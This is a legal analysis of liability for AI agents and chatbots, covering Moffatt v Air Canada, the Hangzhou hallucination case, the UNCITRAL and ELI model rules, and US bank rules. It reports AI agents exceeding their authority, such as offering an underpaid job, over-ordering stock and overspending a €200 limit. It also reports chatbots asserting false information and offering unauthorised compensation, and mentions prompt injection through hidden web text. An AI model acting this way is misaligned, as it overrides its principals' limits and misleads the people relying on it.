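Some AI agents now deal with people who depend on the result. During the second phase of Project Vend, an employee reported shoplifting, and the AI agent asked the employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone and that the rate was well below California's minimum wage. Under California law, anyone who took the job and did the work could have claimed the minimum wage despite agreeing to less. The same agent and its AI manager also nearly agreed to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until another employee told them that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures.

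Andon Labs went further in April 2026 when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It also manages their shifts and has made some scheduling errors. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. The workers therefore have a company to sue if their wages do not arrive, even though an AI agent hired them.

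*On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna itself generated, says that Luna also made deals with local artists to sell their work on consignment, which usually means that the artist owns each piece until the shop sells it. The claim deserves some caution, given the imaginary signing at Evergreen Terrace. If the deals are real, the artists would seek payment from Andon Labs, because Luna cannot legally hold their work or owe them the proceeds.

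The shop's suppliers have had less to worry about. Luna placed large orders that the shop did not need, including the candle order that gave Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) its headline. Willison (2026) reports that Mona, an AI agent at a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. An egg supplier would have no reason to know that the stove was missing, so the café would normally have to pay for the eggs.

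## When a business's chatbot makes a promise

The egg supplier can bill the Stockholm café only if the order from the café's AI agent counts as the café's own, and hardly anyone would deny that it does. But chatbots also generate statements about refunds, guarantees and compensation that nobody at the company approved, and companies have denied in court that those statements were theirs.

### Article 7 of the Model Law

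Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it is when software sends a message. UNCITRAL has in mind a framework contract between two companies, or the rules of a platform that both have joined. A furniture marketplace could provide that every quote from a seller's registered account counts as the seller's, whatever software wrote it. Such a rule can cover messages the software sent before there was any contract.

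Most people who open a chat window have not agreed to such a procedure. Article 7 then attributes an action, such as quoting a price, to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", meaning the purpose of carrying out that action. UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. It may matter who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who gained from the action, what the contract was for, and what is usual in the trade or between these parties. That person need not have known what the system was doing at each step, and the court does not have to work out what they were thinking.

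Suppose the furniture retailer rents its AI agent from a software company. The software company runs the system and may have more control over its behaviour than the retailer. But the retailer put the AI agent on its website to sell desks, gave it the price list and would have received the money. Most of the factors therefore favour attributing the agent's actions to the retailer, and UNCITRAL is explicit that operating the system is not the test. The third paragraph of article 7 also prevents the retailer from disowning the €90 price solely because it was unexpected.

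Attribution alone does not make the retailer liable, just as proving that a manager signed a letter does not prove that the letter contains a promise. The fourth paragraph of Article 7 leaves liability to other law, and the article does not change the law of agency. If a shop assistant uses the AI agent to answer a customer, a court may attribute the answer to the assistant and then use agency law to hold the shop to it.

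The factors have no fixed weights, so they help most when they all support the same conclusion. The courts that have dealt with chatbots' promises had no such list, and two of their decisions seem at first to contradict each other.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to her funeral. The site's chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on bereavement travel. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* points out that this page contradicted the chatbot, as it said Air Canada did not give the reduced fare to people who had already travelled.

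Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, flew, and applied for the refund in time. Air Canada refused. According to Business Law Today, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but an employee pointed out that the link had been there all along.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal treated his case as negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort and so does not depend on a promise. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement through the chatbot was untrue or misleading, that it was negligent in making the statement, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or should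 have to check one part of a website against another. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

According to the passage of the decision quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal concluded that "in effect" the airline was treating the chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. Many accounts say that Air Canada itself claimed the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the case became famous for that argument, though the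 airline may not quite have made it. The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human had given the information, since companies are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers.

The decision binds no other court, and Hedley (2024), who opened a discussion of it on a mailing list for private lawyers, called it low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases on automated tools that a company had programmed in advance. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not know what kind of software it was dealing with. That limits what we can learn about AI from the decision, but it also means that the reasoning does not depend on the technology.

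### A wrong statement and a broken promise

Moffatt's choice of claim cost him little, because a tribunal that enforced the refund as a promise would have given him about the same sum. The choice matters much more for the buyer of the 40 desks. If the retailer has to keep its promise, she can claim €32,400. If she can complain only that the retailer misled her, damages are usually meant to put her where she would have been had she never read the false statement. If she turned down another shop's offer of €850 a desk because of the €90 quote, and then had to pay €900, she has lost 40 × €50 = €2,000.

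The two claims also differ on fault. A retailer that tested its AI agent thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim because it took reasonable care, but reasonable care is no defence to an ordinary claim for breaking a promise to deliver desks. So *Moffatt* is good authority that a chatbot's words are the company's words, but not that those words form a contract.

Some customers have a contractual claim anyway. In England, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account in deciding to buy. This covers statements made "by or on behalf of the trader", so a court would again have to decide whether a chatbot's statements count as the trader's. An English court that agreed with the Canadian tribunal on that point could treat a refund policy described by a chatbot as a term of the contract. The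 owner of a small firm buying office desks is not a consumer, so she could not use this rule.

### The assistant that offered ¥100,000

In China, a man named Liang tried to hold a developer to a promise that its AI model had generated. The company ran a general-purpose assistant, built on its own model, for finding information and writing text. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Zhejiang Legal Daily, 浙江法治报, 2026), which calls the case the country's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", or false output that a model presents as fact.

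Liang had accepted the user agreement when he registered in March 2025. On 29 June he asked about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. He objected, but the assistant kept replying that the campus existed and offered him ¥100,000 in compensation if its content was wrong. After he pasted in details from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, for ¥9,999.

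The court held that the offer was not a declaration of intention by the developer, and gave four reasons. AI is not a person in civil law and so cannot act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative. The developer had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions. Neither common opinion nor trade practice gave Liang good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise. There was also no evidence that the developer had indicated it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

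Liang also lost his claim that the false information had harmed him. The court applied ordinary fault liability and found that the developer had been careful enough. The developer had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Liang had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or had lost anything else.

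Neither side appealed. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) places it in December 2025 and cites a court announcement of 29 December that the judgment had taken effect. The earlier date must be right. The full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so the court's reasons are known from summaries.

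The first reason is too broad by itself. Air Canada's chatbot was not a person either, and neither is a letter, yet a letter can carry a promise. If lack of legal status were enough, no business in China would ever have to honour what its chatbot told a customer. The second reason avoids that result, since it implies that a company that uses a model to communicate its intentions may be bound by the output. Sixth Tone reports a similar point, that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

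### Do the two cases conflict?

The results differ mainly because Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its fares, while the Chinese developer supplied a tool for generating text on subjects its users chose. If everything such a tool generated were the developer's declaration, the developer would be answerable for millions of essays, draft contracts and invented dialogues. The Model Law would probably lead to the same result in Liang's case, because Liang was using the assistant to find out about universities and nobody was using it to offer compensation.

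Liang has a better argument than this comparison suggests, however, because the promise was about the developer's own service. If a user asks a general assistant what its subscription costs or whether he can get a refund, the developer is as well placed to get the answer right as Air Canada was, and the user has no more obvious source. For those few questions, a general assistant is much like a company's customer-service chatbot. The distinction between the two kinds of chatbot therefore cannot decide every case, because a single conversation may include statements about the developer's service as well as statements about other subjects.

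Liang's difficulty was that he had not relied on the promise. When the assistant offered him money, he already believed that the information was false and had said so. His only response to the offer was to sue. Moffatt, by contrast, bought two expensive tickets after reading that he could claim part of the price back, and he had a screenshot of the conversation.

The statements also differed in how believable they were. An airline may well refund part of a fare after a bereavement, so a customer has no reason to be suspicious when its chatbot describes such a policy. Few people would expect a company to pay ¥100,000 for a wrong answer about a campus. The Hangzhou court held that AI cannot be an agent, but its reasoning on reliance comes close to apparent authority. That reasoning might also protect the retailer if its AI agent promised to buy the desks back in ten years at full price.

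Although the two decisions had different results, both assessed fault by whether the company had taken reasonable care. Air Canada failed that test and the Chinese developer passed it. According to CTILS, the Chinese court thought the developer was technically unable to check every answer to unpredictable questions in all fields of knowledge. Air Canada had only one bereavement policy and could have tested the chatbot on it before customers used it. A warning that AI makes mistakes is also more reasonable from a company whose assistant answers questions about everything than from one whose chatbot explains the company's own prices.

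But the decisions differ on whether a chatbot can be a business's messenger. The Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and so as a way for the airline to communicate. The Hangzhou court denied that AI can be a messenger. A Chinese retailer could quote that statement against a customer, and some businesses have already tried similar arguments.

### How Chinese lawyers have read the ruling since

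*AI客服承诺不实怎么办* (Qi 齐, 2026), a *People's Daily* article on false promises by customer-service AI, describes a complaint from a man named Gong, who was buying a used car through an app. Before he paid a ¥2,000 deposit, the app's official chatbot told him that the ¥28,700 price included the transfer and registration fees. A salesperson then asked for another ¥1,000 for the transfer, and Gong wanted his deposit back. The China Consumers Association, which published the case, has seen other businesses refuse to honour a chatbot's offer, saying that AI answers "do not represent the company's position".

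The association rejects that excuse. It accepts that a customer-service chatbot cannot be liable itself, but regards it as a tool of the business and its output as part of the service. But an answer from a general assistant run by someone else usually does not commit the seller. Zhong (钟, 2026), in *AI客服“已读乱回”，责任该谁担？*, describes a consumer who asked AI for help with a complaint and received a "letter of commitment to pay compensation" that turned out to be worthless. That consumer was in much the same position as Liang.

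Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing intermediate court, made a similar distinction in November 2026, according to *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (Beijing Daily [北京日报], 2026). Li would first ask who deployed the chatbot. If the shop did, a definite answer such as "full refund if the goods are damaged in transit" can become a term of the sale, while a vague one such as "we will try to sort it out" usually cannot. The product page, the order terms and later messages also matter. A customer who knew or should have known that the answer was an obvious error cannot insist that the shop take full responsibility for it.

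Courts don't have to follow the association or Li, but their view makes better sense of the Hangzhou ruling than a literal reading of its first reason does. Under that view, Chinese law on a shop's own chatbot is close to *Moffatt*, and goes further in one respect, because Li is talking about terms of the contract and the Canadian tribunal was not.

The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, but it does not settle this point. Its general liability rule covers torts, for which courts should require fault unless a statute says otherwise. *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (Zhao) explains that the guidance creates no new law and places responsibility on the people and companies that develop, provide or use AI. The Hangzhou case does not give developers general immunity. *技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 人民法院报, 2026), an article on how the guidance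 was drafted, mentions a second hallucination case, in which a court held the provider liable after a model made up criminal charges.

### California removes one defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the argument that the Canadian tribunal found remarkable. When a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used it may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

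The statute leaves defendants their other defences. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else's conduct. If Liang had sued in California, the developer could not have argued that the assistant acted by itself, but it could have argued that he suffered no loss, that its warnings were clear and that no sensible user would have believed the offer. Those are largely the points on which he lost in Hangzhou.

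AB 316 also does not turn a chatbot's output into the deployer's promise. It bars a defence, which matters only if the plaintiff already has a claim. Its wording about causing harm suits a claim like Moffatt's better than a claim for desks that never arrived. A Californian court might treat the loss of a bargain as harm, but the buyer would first have to show that there was a bargain under ordinary contract law and the state's version of UETA.

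### Whose €90 was it?

Under the Model Law, the message quoting €90 counts as the retailer's, whose AI agent was selling its desks on its own website. *Moffatt* supports that result, and so does Li's approach to a shop's own chatbot. The Hangzhou ruling is little help to the retailer, because the retailer had deployed the AI agent to quote prices. A notice saying "AI can make mistakes" probably would not change whose message it was, though it might make a buyer more likely to doubt such a low price. Mistake is still the retailer's better defence, but it would not help in variant A.

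Now suppose that instead of visiting the retailer's website, the owner asked a general assistant what the retailer charges for 40 desks, and it wrongly answered "€90 each, guaranteed". The retailer did not deploy or instruct that assistant and may not know that the conversation took place. Under the Chinese consumer association's approach, the answer does not commit the retailer. If other courts follow Hangzhou, it does not commit the developer either.

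Attributing the price is harder if the retailer has connected its catalogue to the general assistant so that people can buy without leaving the chat. The developer runs the assistant and controls how it presents the desks, while the retailer supplies the prices and makes the sale. If the assistant then shows €90 where the catalogue has €900, some factors under article 7 favour attributing the price to the developer and others to the retailer, and a judge could reasonably choose either. The assistant may also be acting for the buyer, which would link her to the message too. An agreed procedure would be most useful here. The developer could require retailers to honour any price the assistant displays, or could provide that no price is binding until the retailer's own system has confirmed it. The second rule would protect the retailer from the missing zero, provided the buyer had agreed to it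 before ordering.

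## When a customer's own AI agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a man in Hamburg tells his AI agent to spend no more than €200 on a desk chair for his flat, gives it his payment details and goes out. The agent orders a €650 chair from the furniture retailer. Because he is buying for personal use, he counts as a consumer and has some protections that the owner of the small firm lacked.

In this case the AI agent overstepped a clear instruction. If the customer had asked only for "a good chair for long hours", a €650 chair would have been a fair reading of that vague instruction. A third party might also have misled the AI agent, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page to pick the most expensive chair.

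*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) lists wrong products, broken spending limits and prompt injection among the errors that AI agents may make. It finds that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how the consumer, the retailer and the company behind the AI agent should share the loss. The consumer may have a claim against the retailer under contract law or against their bank under payment law, and one claim can succeed even if the other fails.

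### A limit the shop cannot see

If the AI agent is a tool, the order is the man's own, and his €200 limit has no more legal effect than a note to himself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets UETA similarly for AI agents that shop. The main exception it identifies, for errors the user had no chance to prevent or correct, is part of the law of mistake.

Agency law would probably lead to the same result. The AI agent had no actual authority to spend €650, but the man let it approach shops with his name and working payment details, and nobody told the retailer about a limit. The retailer could argue that he made the AI agent appear authorised to buy an ordinary chair at its list price.

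He would have a much better case if the retailer had known about the limit. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols, which are shared formats for messages between AI agents and shops, that can include the limits of the user's permission. If the order arrived with a machine-readable maximum of €200 and the retailer's system accepted €650 anyway, the retailer could hardly claim that it had relied on an appearance of authority, since its software could easily have compared the two numbers.

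In the European Union, the man might escape the contract. Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires an online shop to get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that the order obliges him to pay, usually by pressing a suitably labelled button. Otherwise, he is not bound by the order. Busch thinks it unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer, and an agent that orders through an API has no button to press. If only a human could give it, the man would owe nothing for the €650 chair. But a customer whose AI agent had bought the right chair could also refuse to pay, and shops would soon stop selling to AI agents. Busch suggests making clear that an AI agent may give the acknowledgement.

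The right to withdraw would help him more. EU consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason, and get their money back. He may have to pay for return postage, but he does not have to prove anything about his instructions. The right does not cover a chair made to his measurements, a hotel room for fixed dates, or a flight. Travel is one of the things people most want AI agents to book, so who must pay for an unwanted order matters more for travel than for furniture.

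### The European Law Institute's rules for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, has drafted a rule for such cases. Its members adopted the Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts on 15 April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). A "digital assistant" here is an AI-driven application that a consumer uses for contracts, so the term includes the man's AI agent. The rules are a template for legislators and have no legal force of their own.

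The European Law Institute's DACC Model Rules deal separately with the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier and the contract that the assistant helps the consumer make with a shop. For the contract with the shop, the assistant's actions count as the consumer's by default, but Article 22 limits this. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the limit as follows: the consumer is not responsible for an assistant that departs from reasonable expectations, for example because it malfunctions or overreaches.

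Spending €650 against a limit of €200 looks like overreach, so the man would have a good argument that the order was not his. His case would be stronger under article 22 than under article 7 of the Model Law, which prevents a user from disowning an action merely because it was unexpected.

The retailer, though, did nothing wrong. It sold a chair at the list price to what looked like a willing customer. At the European Law Institute's webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. She also doubted that the rules really depart from agency law, because they call assistants tools but give them features that resemble a legal agent's. Article 22, for example, works rather like a limit on authority. If a court judged reasonable expectations only from the consumer's side, the retailer would not have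 the protection of apparent authority, but a court that considered what the retailer could see might make the man pay.

Article 22 would help him less if his instruction had been vague. Office chairs cost from €60 to well over €1,000, and someone who asks for a good one without naming a price can reasonably expect to get a €650 chair. He would have a case only if the choice was extreme, such as an antique chair at €20,000. His position would be stronger if hidden text on a web page had misled the AI agent, since few people expect their shopping software to follow a stranger's instructions. The retailer would then lose the sale even if it had no connection with the stranger.

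The rules also place duties on the supplier of the assistant, which could prevent many of these disputes. Article 6 requires the supplier either to build in a step where the consumer confirms or can object to a purchase, or to let consumers opt out entirely. Under article 12, as Busch describes it, the supplier must disclose possible conflicts of interest, such as a commission from the shop that sold the €650 chair. Article 15 requires the supplier to warn users about any problematic trading partners it becomes aware of. The rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could matter to a retailer that has lost a sale because of someone else's faulty software.

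A confirmation step would have shown the man the €650 chair before the AI agent ordered it. But if he had pressed "yes" without looking, it would have weakened his claim, because he could hardly have called the purchase unexpected. People who have to confirm every packet of printer paper tend to stop reading. Busch mentions a compromise in which the AI agent must ask again only above a certain value or for certain types of product. With a threshold of €200, the AI agent could have bought the chair the man wanted without asking, but would have had to ask about the €650 one.

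Tang thought that some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, likewise warned about rigid obligations, though he praised the project for adding legal certainty. Consumer groups want the EU to act. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which lists what the European consumer organisation BEUC wants from a planned reform, calls for an assessment of how consumer law applies when AI makes or alters contracts by itself.

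### The draft terms for businesses

The Institute is also working with UNCITRAL on terms that companies could put into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out a working draft dated 28 May 2026. The terms may change, because the Institute's governing bodies have not approved the draft and the project is scheduled to run until March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

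Like the consumer rules, the draft starts by making each business bear the legal effects of the automated system it uses. The parties can then agree on an exception for an "unexpected outcome", choosing from the draft's three definitions: an outcome that falls outside limits in the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that deviates from the settings the user gave the system in accordance with the contract.

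Suppose the small firm and the retailer have a framework contract that lets the firm's AI agent buy chairs for up to €200 each, and it orders one for €650. The order is then an unexpected outcome under the first definition. What follows depends on which of four options the companies chose:

| Option | Does the firm have to take the €650 chair? |
|---|---|
| A | No |
| B | Yes, unless it objects promptly and the retailer agrees to release it |
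| C | No, but it must promptly tell the retailer whether it rejects or accepts the order |
| D | No if it rejects the order promptly, yes if it stays silent or delays |

Option A is the easiest to abuse. The firm could keep quiet about the error for a month, see whether chairs became more expensive, and then decide whether to mention it. Option C is meant to make the firm state its choice, but it doesn't specify what happens if the firm sends neither kind of notice. Option D lets the retailer treat silence as acceptance, which seems the most workable rule for a company that has to decide whether to deliver the order.

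These terms would bind only companies that had agreed to them, either directly or by joining a platform that uses them. A consumer whose country enacted article 22 would be protected by it without negotiating, but the firm would have only the exception it had negotiated. If its contract had none, the firm would normally have to pay for the chair.

### When an American bank has to refund the payment

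Now suppose the customer lives in Ohio and the AI agent pays from his bank account. He asks the bank to return the $650. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. If he reports it later, he can lose up to $500. If he still has not reported the problem 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing it, he may have to bear the full loss from any further transfers. Card networks often protect customers more than this. Visa and Mastercard eventually made zero liability the normal expectation, according to *AI in banking*, an article by Backbase, which sells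 software to banks.

These caps do not apply if the customer gave his card, code or other means of access to the person who made the transfer. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, he is fully liable even when that person exceeds the authority he gave, until he tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Backbase gives the example of someone who hands a friend his payment cards to buy him a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla, the bank does not have to refund the purchase.

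This definition is slightly awkward to apply to an AI agent because it refers to a transfer by a "person", and software is not one. The bank could argue that the customer made the transfer himself, using a tool, or that the company running the AI agent made it and he had given that company access. Under either argument, he bears the full $650 cost, not just the $450 above his limit. The bank would also say that he benefited from the transfer because he received a chair.

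Paying by credit card would probably not help the customer much. The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the user had neither actual nor apparent authority. In *Martin v American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cardholder had authorised the use by voluntarily handing over the card, so the $50 cap did not protect him. A spending limit that a customer gives only to his AI agent looks very similar to the $500 limit that Martin gave his associate.

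The result may be different if an outsider caused the payment. Suppose hackers steal the customer's login from the company that runs his AI agent and use it to empty his account. He gave the login to the company but not to the hackers, so the transfers are probably unauthorised and the caps on his liability should apply. Carelessness with a password does not raise the caps under Regulation E.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. The AI agent reads text that a fraudster planted, then sends the money itself with a login that the customer gave it. The customer would argue that the fraudster started the transfer. The bank would compare the customer to someone who believes a false story and sends the money himself, and American banks generally do not have to refund those payments under Regulation E. Neither the act nor the regulation was written with this situation in mind, and a court could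 accept either argument.

### What the banks tell their customers

In October 2026, several large American banks moved to restrict AI agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi did not allow other companies' AI agents to log in to its customers' accounts, though customers could still let some providers read their account information. Bank of America was restricting access until it worked out who would be liable for payments that an AI agent authorised, and it wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also planned to block AI agents.

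In November, banks changed their terms to cover customers who use their own AI agents. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post relaying TechCrunch's reporting, describes Citi's new user agreement. Customers who give another company's AI tool access to an account are responsible for what happens through it, including what hackers do if they break into the tool or it leaks the login. The agreement treats everything such an agent does as the customer's own act, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. Wells Fargo followed, as PYMNTS reported on 24 November in *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

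For the $650 chair, terms like Citi's change very little, because the customer would probably have borne the loss without them. They would matter much more after a hack, but the Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. If the hackers' transfers are unauthorised under the act, Citi cannot make them authorised by calling them the customer's own. The clause could still harm a customer who reads it and never asks for his money back. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking into whether such policies are unfair.

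Banks have reason to be concerned, because they cannot test every AI tool that customers might trust with a password. A Citi spokesperson told TechCrunch that the bank wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials". But Inteligencia points out that Citi's own AI agents are exempt from the added liability, so the same mistake could cost a customer more if a competitor's software made it. Citi does know more about its own agents, but banks also have a commercial reason to discourage the others. Albu reports that banks have told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

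American Express has chosen almost the opposite policy. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes a new scheme that extends the company's purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, and a system for checking that each transaction matches what the user intended. A card company can more easily afford to offer this protection if its system has a record of the $200 limit before it approves the payment.

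### Who pays for the €650 chair

In the Hamburg example, suppose that returning the chair costs €40 and that it would fetch €400 second-hand. If the order binds the man but he can withdraw from it, he gets €650 back and loses only the €40. If the chair is made to measure, he cannot withdraw, and selling it for €400 leaves him €250 worse off. Under article 22, he would probably get the full €650 back, and the retailer would bear the €250 loss instead. None of these rules would normally let him keep the chair for €200, because the retailer never agreed to sell it at that price.

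The table shows who would probably bear the loss at first, assuming that the customer cannot return the goods and that the retailer neither knew of the limit nor planted the hidden text. The first four rows cover the buyer and the retailer, and the last two cover an American customer and his bank.

| Rule | AI agent exceeds the limit | Instruction was vague | Outsider misleads the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
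| AI agent as a tool | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Agency law, by analogy | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Article 22 for consumers | Retailer | Customer | Retailer |
| Draft business terms, option A | Retailer, if the contract set the limit | Buying firm | Retailer, if the outcome counts as unexpected |
| Regulation E | Customer | Customer | Unclear for planted text, bank for a stolen login |
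| Citi's terms | Customer | Customer | Customer, unless the statute overrides them |

A customer who gives vague instructions has to pay under every rule, so a confirmation step protects him better than a legal defence. A customer with a firm spending limit can enforce it through the payment system. Desai and Riedl describe an AI agent whose attempt to buy a $24 million book fails because the price exceeds the user's credit limit. They argue that existing checks on payments and returns already stop the worst errors, and that shops and banks would shut out an AI company whose software caused too many of them. That is plausible for a $24 million book, but most credit limits are well above €650. To block the purchase of the chair, the man would have needed a card that declined any payment over €200. The retailer would then have kept the chair, though it might have argued that the order was binding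 despite the failed payment.

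## Whether anyone agreed when no human read the terms

The man in Hamburg asked for a chair, but he didn't ask for the retailer's terms of sale, which might limit its liability for late delivery. His AI agent accepted those terms along with the price. In variant B of the forty desks, no human on either side read anything before the deal was done. A contract needs agreement, so a lawyer who wants to enforce one of these deals has to explain who agreed to what.

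### Agreement without a thought behind it

American law students usually learn the objective test from *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954). After an evening of drinking, Zehmer signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill promising to sell Lucy his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking. Virginia's highest court made him sell because Lucy had reasonably taken him seriously. It wrote that the "mental assent of the parties is not requisite". A retailer that never thought about the 40 desks is in no better position than Zehmer.

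Hoffman points out in *Agentic...Zombies?* that, under the less famous half of the case, Lucy himself had to believe that the deal was serious. A human buyer can testify to that belief, but in variant B the owner of the small firm didn't know the deal existed when her AI agent made it. A court could drop the requirement for her, or ask what a sensible buyer who had read the messages would have believed.

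Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, thinks lawyers have taken the objective test too literally. If one language model offered 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepted, a bystander would say they had a contract, yet Toomey finds it absurd that a court should enforce it. On his account, words communicate something only if somebody is using them to communicate, so clouds that happened to spell out a sentence would communicate nothing. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, also concern beings with minds. He concludes that the objective test is a rule of evidence. Courts look at outward signs because they can't trust what Zehmer says afterwards about his private thoughts, but those signs are useful only if he had thoughts they could reveal.

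Hoffman, a contracts professor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts most of this theory but doubts that it fits the disputes courts will see. Businesses deploy AI agents on purpose, and suppliers ship goods because of what those agents accept. If "my agent did it, not me" were a defence, deployers would take more risks and disclaim responsibility more often. He also thinks Toomey dismisses section 14 of UETA, which already provides for contracts made by electronic agents.

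Toomey's answer for some automated deals is that two people can agree beforehand to accept whatever a program generates, and a court then enforces that human agreement. This may work for share traders who have joined the same exchange. The owner and the retailer in variant B made no such agreement, since each only put its own AI agent to work. Hoffman expects most disputes to involve humans who, like them, authorised the AI agent but not the transaction.

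Reliance seems the best reply to Toomey, though it doesn't cover every case. If the owner has turned down another supplier because her AI agent reported a deal, a human is worse off and the law has a reason to protect her. If both sides discover the deal the next morning, before anyone has acted on it, the law lacks that reason. Courts enforce agreements between humans even when no one has acted on them, and section 14 draws no distinction for machines, but Toomey's doubts are strongest in such cases.

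### When the instruction is vague

In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) uses contract doctrine to challenge agreements whose terms no human read. She distinguishes algorithms that fill a gap in an existing contract from algorithms that negotiate one. Two companies that let a program set next month's price have agreed to that method, much as they might agree to pay the market price. A negotiating algorithm chooses the terms, and perhaps the trading partner, before the companies have agreed to anything. Scholz worries most about "black box" negotiators, whose workings humans can't follow.

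Scholz starts from the point that intent in contract law means an outward intention to accept particular terms, not just a general wish to do business. Someone who lets a black box choose the terms has shown only the general wish, at least when the result goes beyond what they could reasonably have anticipated. If the instruction amounts to "do this if it is in my business interest", the user has made an illusory promise, which commits them to nothing and which courts don't enforce. Her clearest example is The DAO, an investment fund run by code, which raised $150 million in 2016 from people who had little idea what it would buy.

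Scholz would enforce many of these contracts through agency law, by treating the algorithm as a "constructive agent" whose deals the company authorised or later ratified. She argues that the tool view is the wrong basis for enforcement, and that courts which rely on it may one day have no basis for enforcing these contracts.

Her argument has a weak step, however. The retailer may have told its AI agent only to "sell what you can on good terms", but the buyer received a definite offer of 40 desks at a stated price. The instruction is as private as Zehmer's joke, so its vagueness should matter just as little under the objective test. An instruction to software is also not a promise to anybody, so it is hard to see how it could be an illusory promise. Scholz also cites *Wood v Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917) for the rule that an agreement to pursue a goal only when profitable is not a contract,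 but the New York court in that case enforced the agreement by reading into it a promise to make reasonable efforts.

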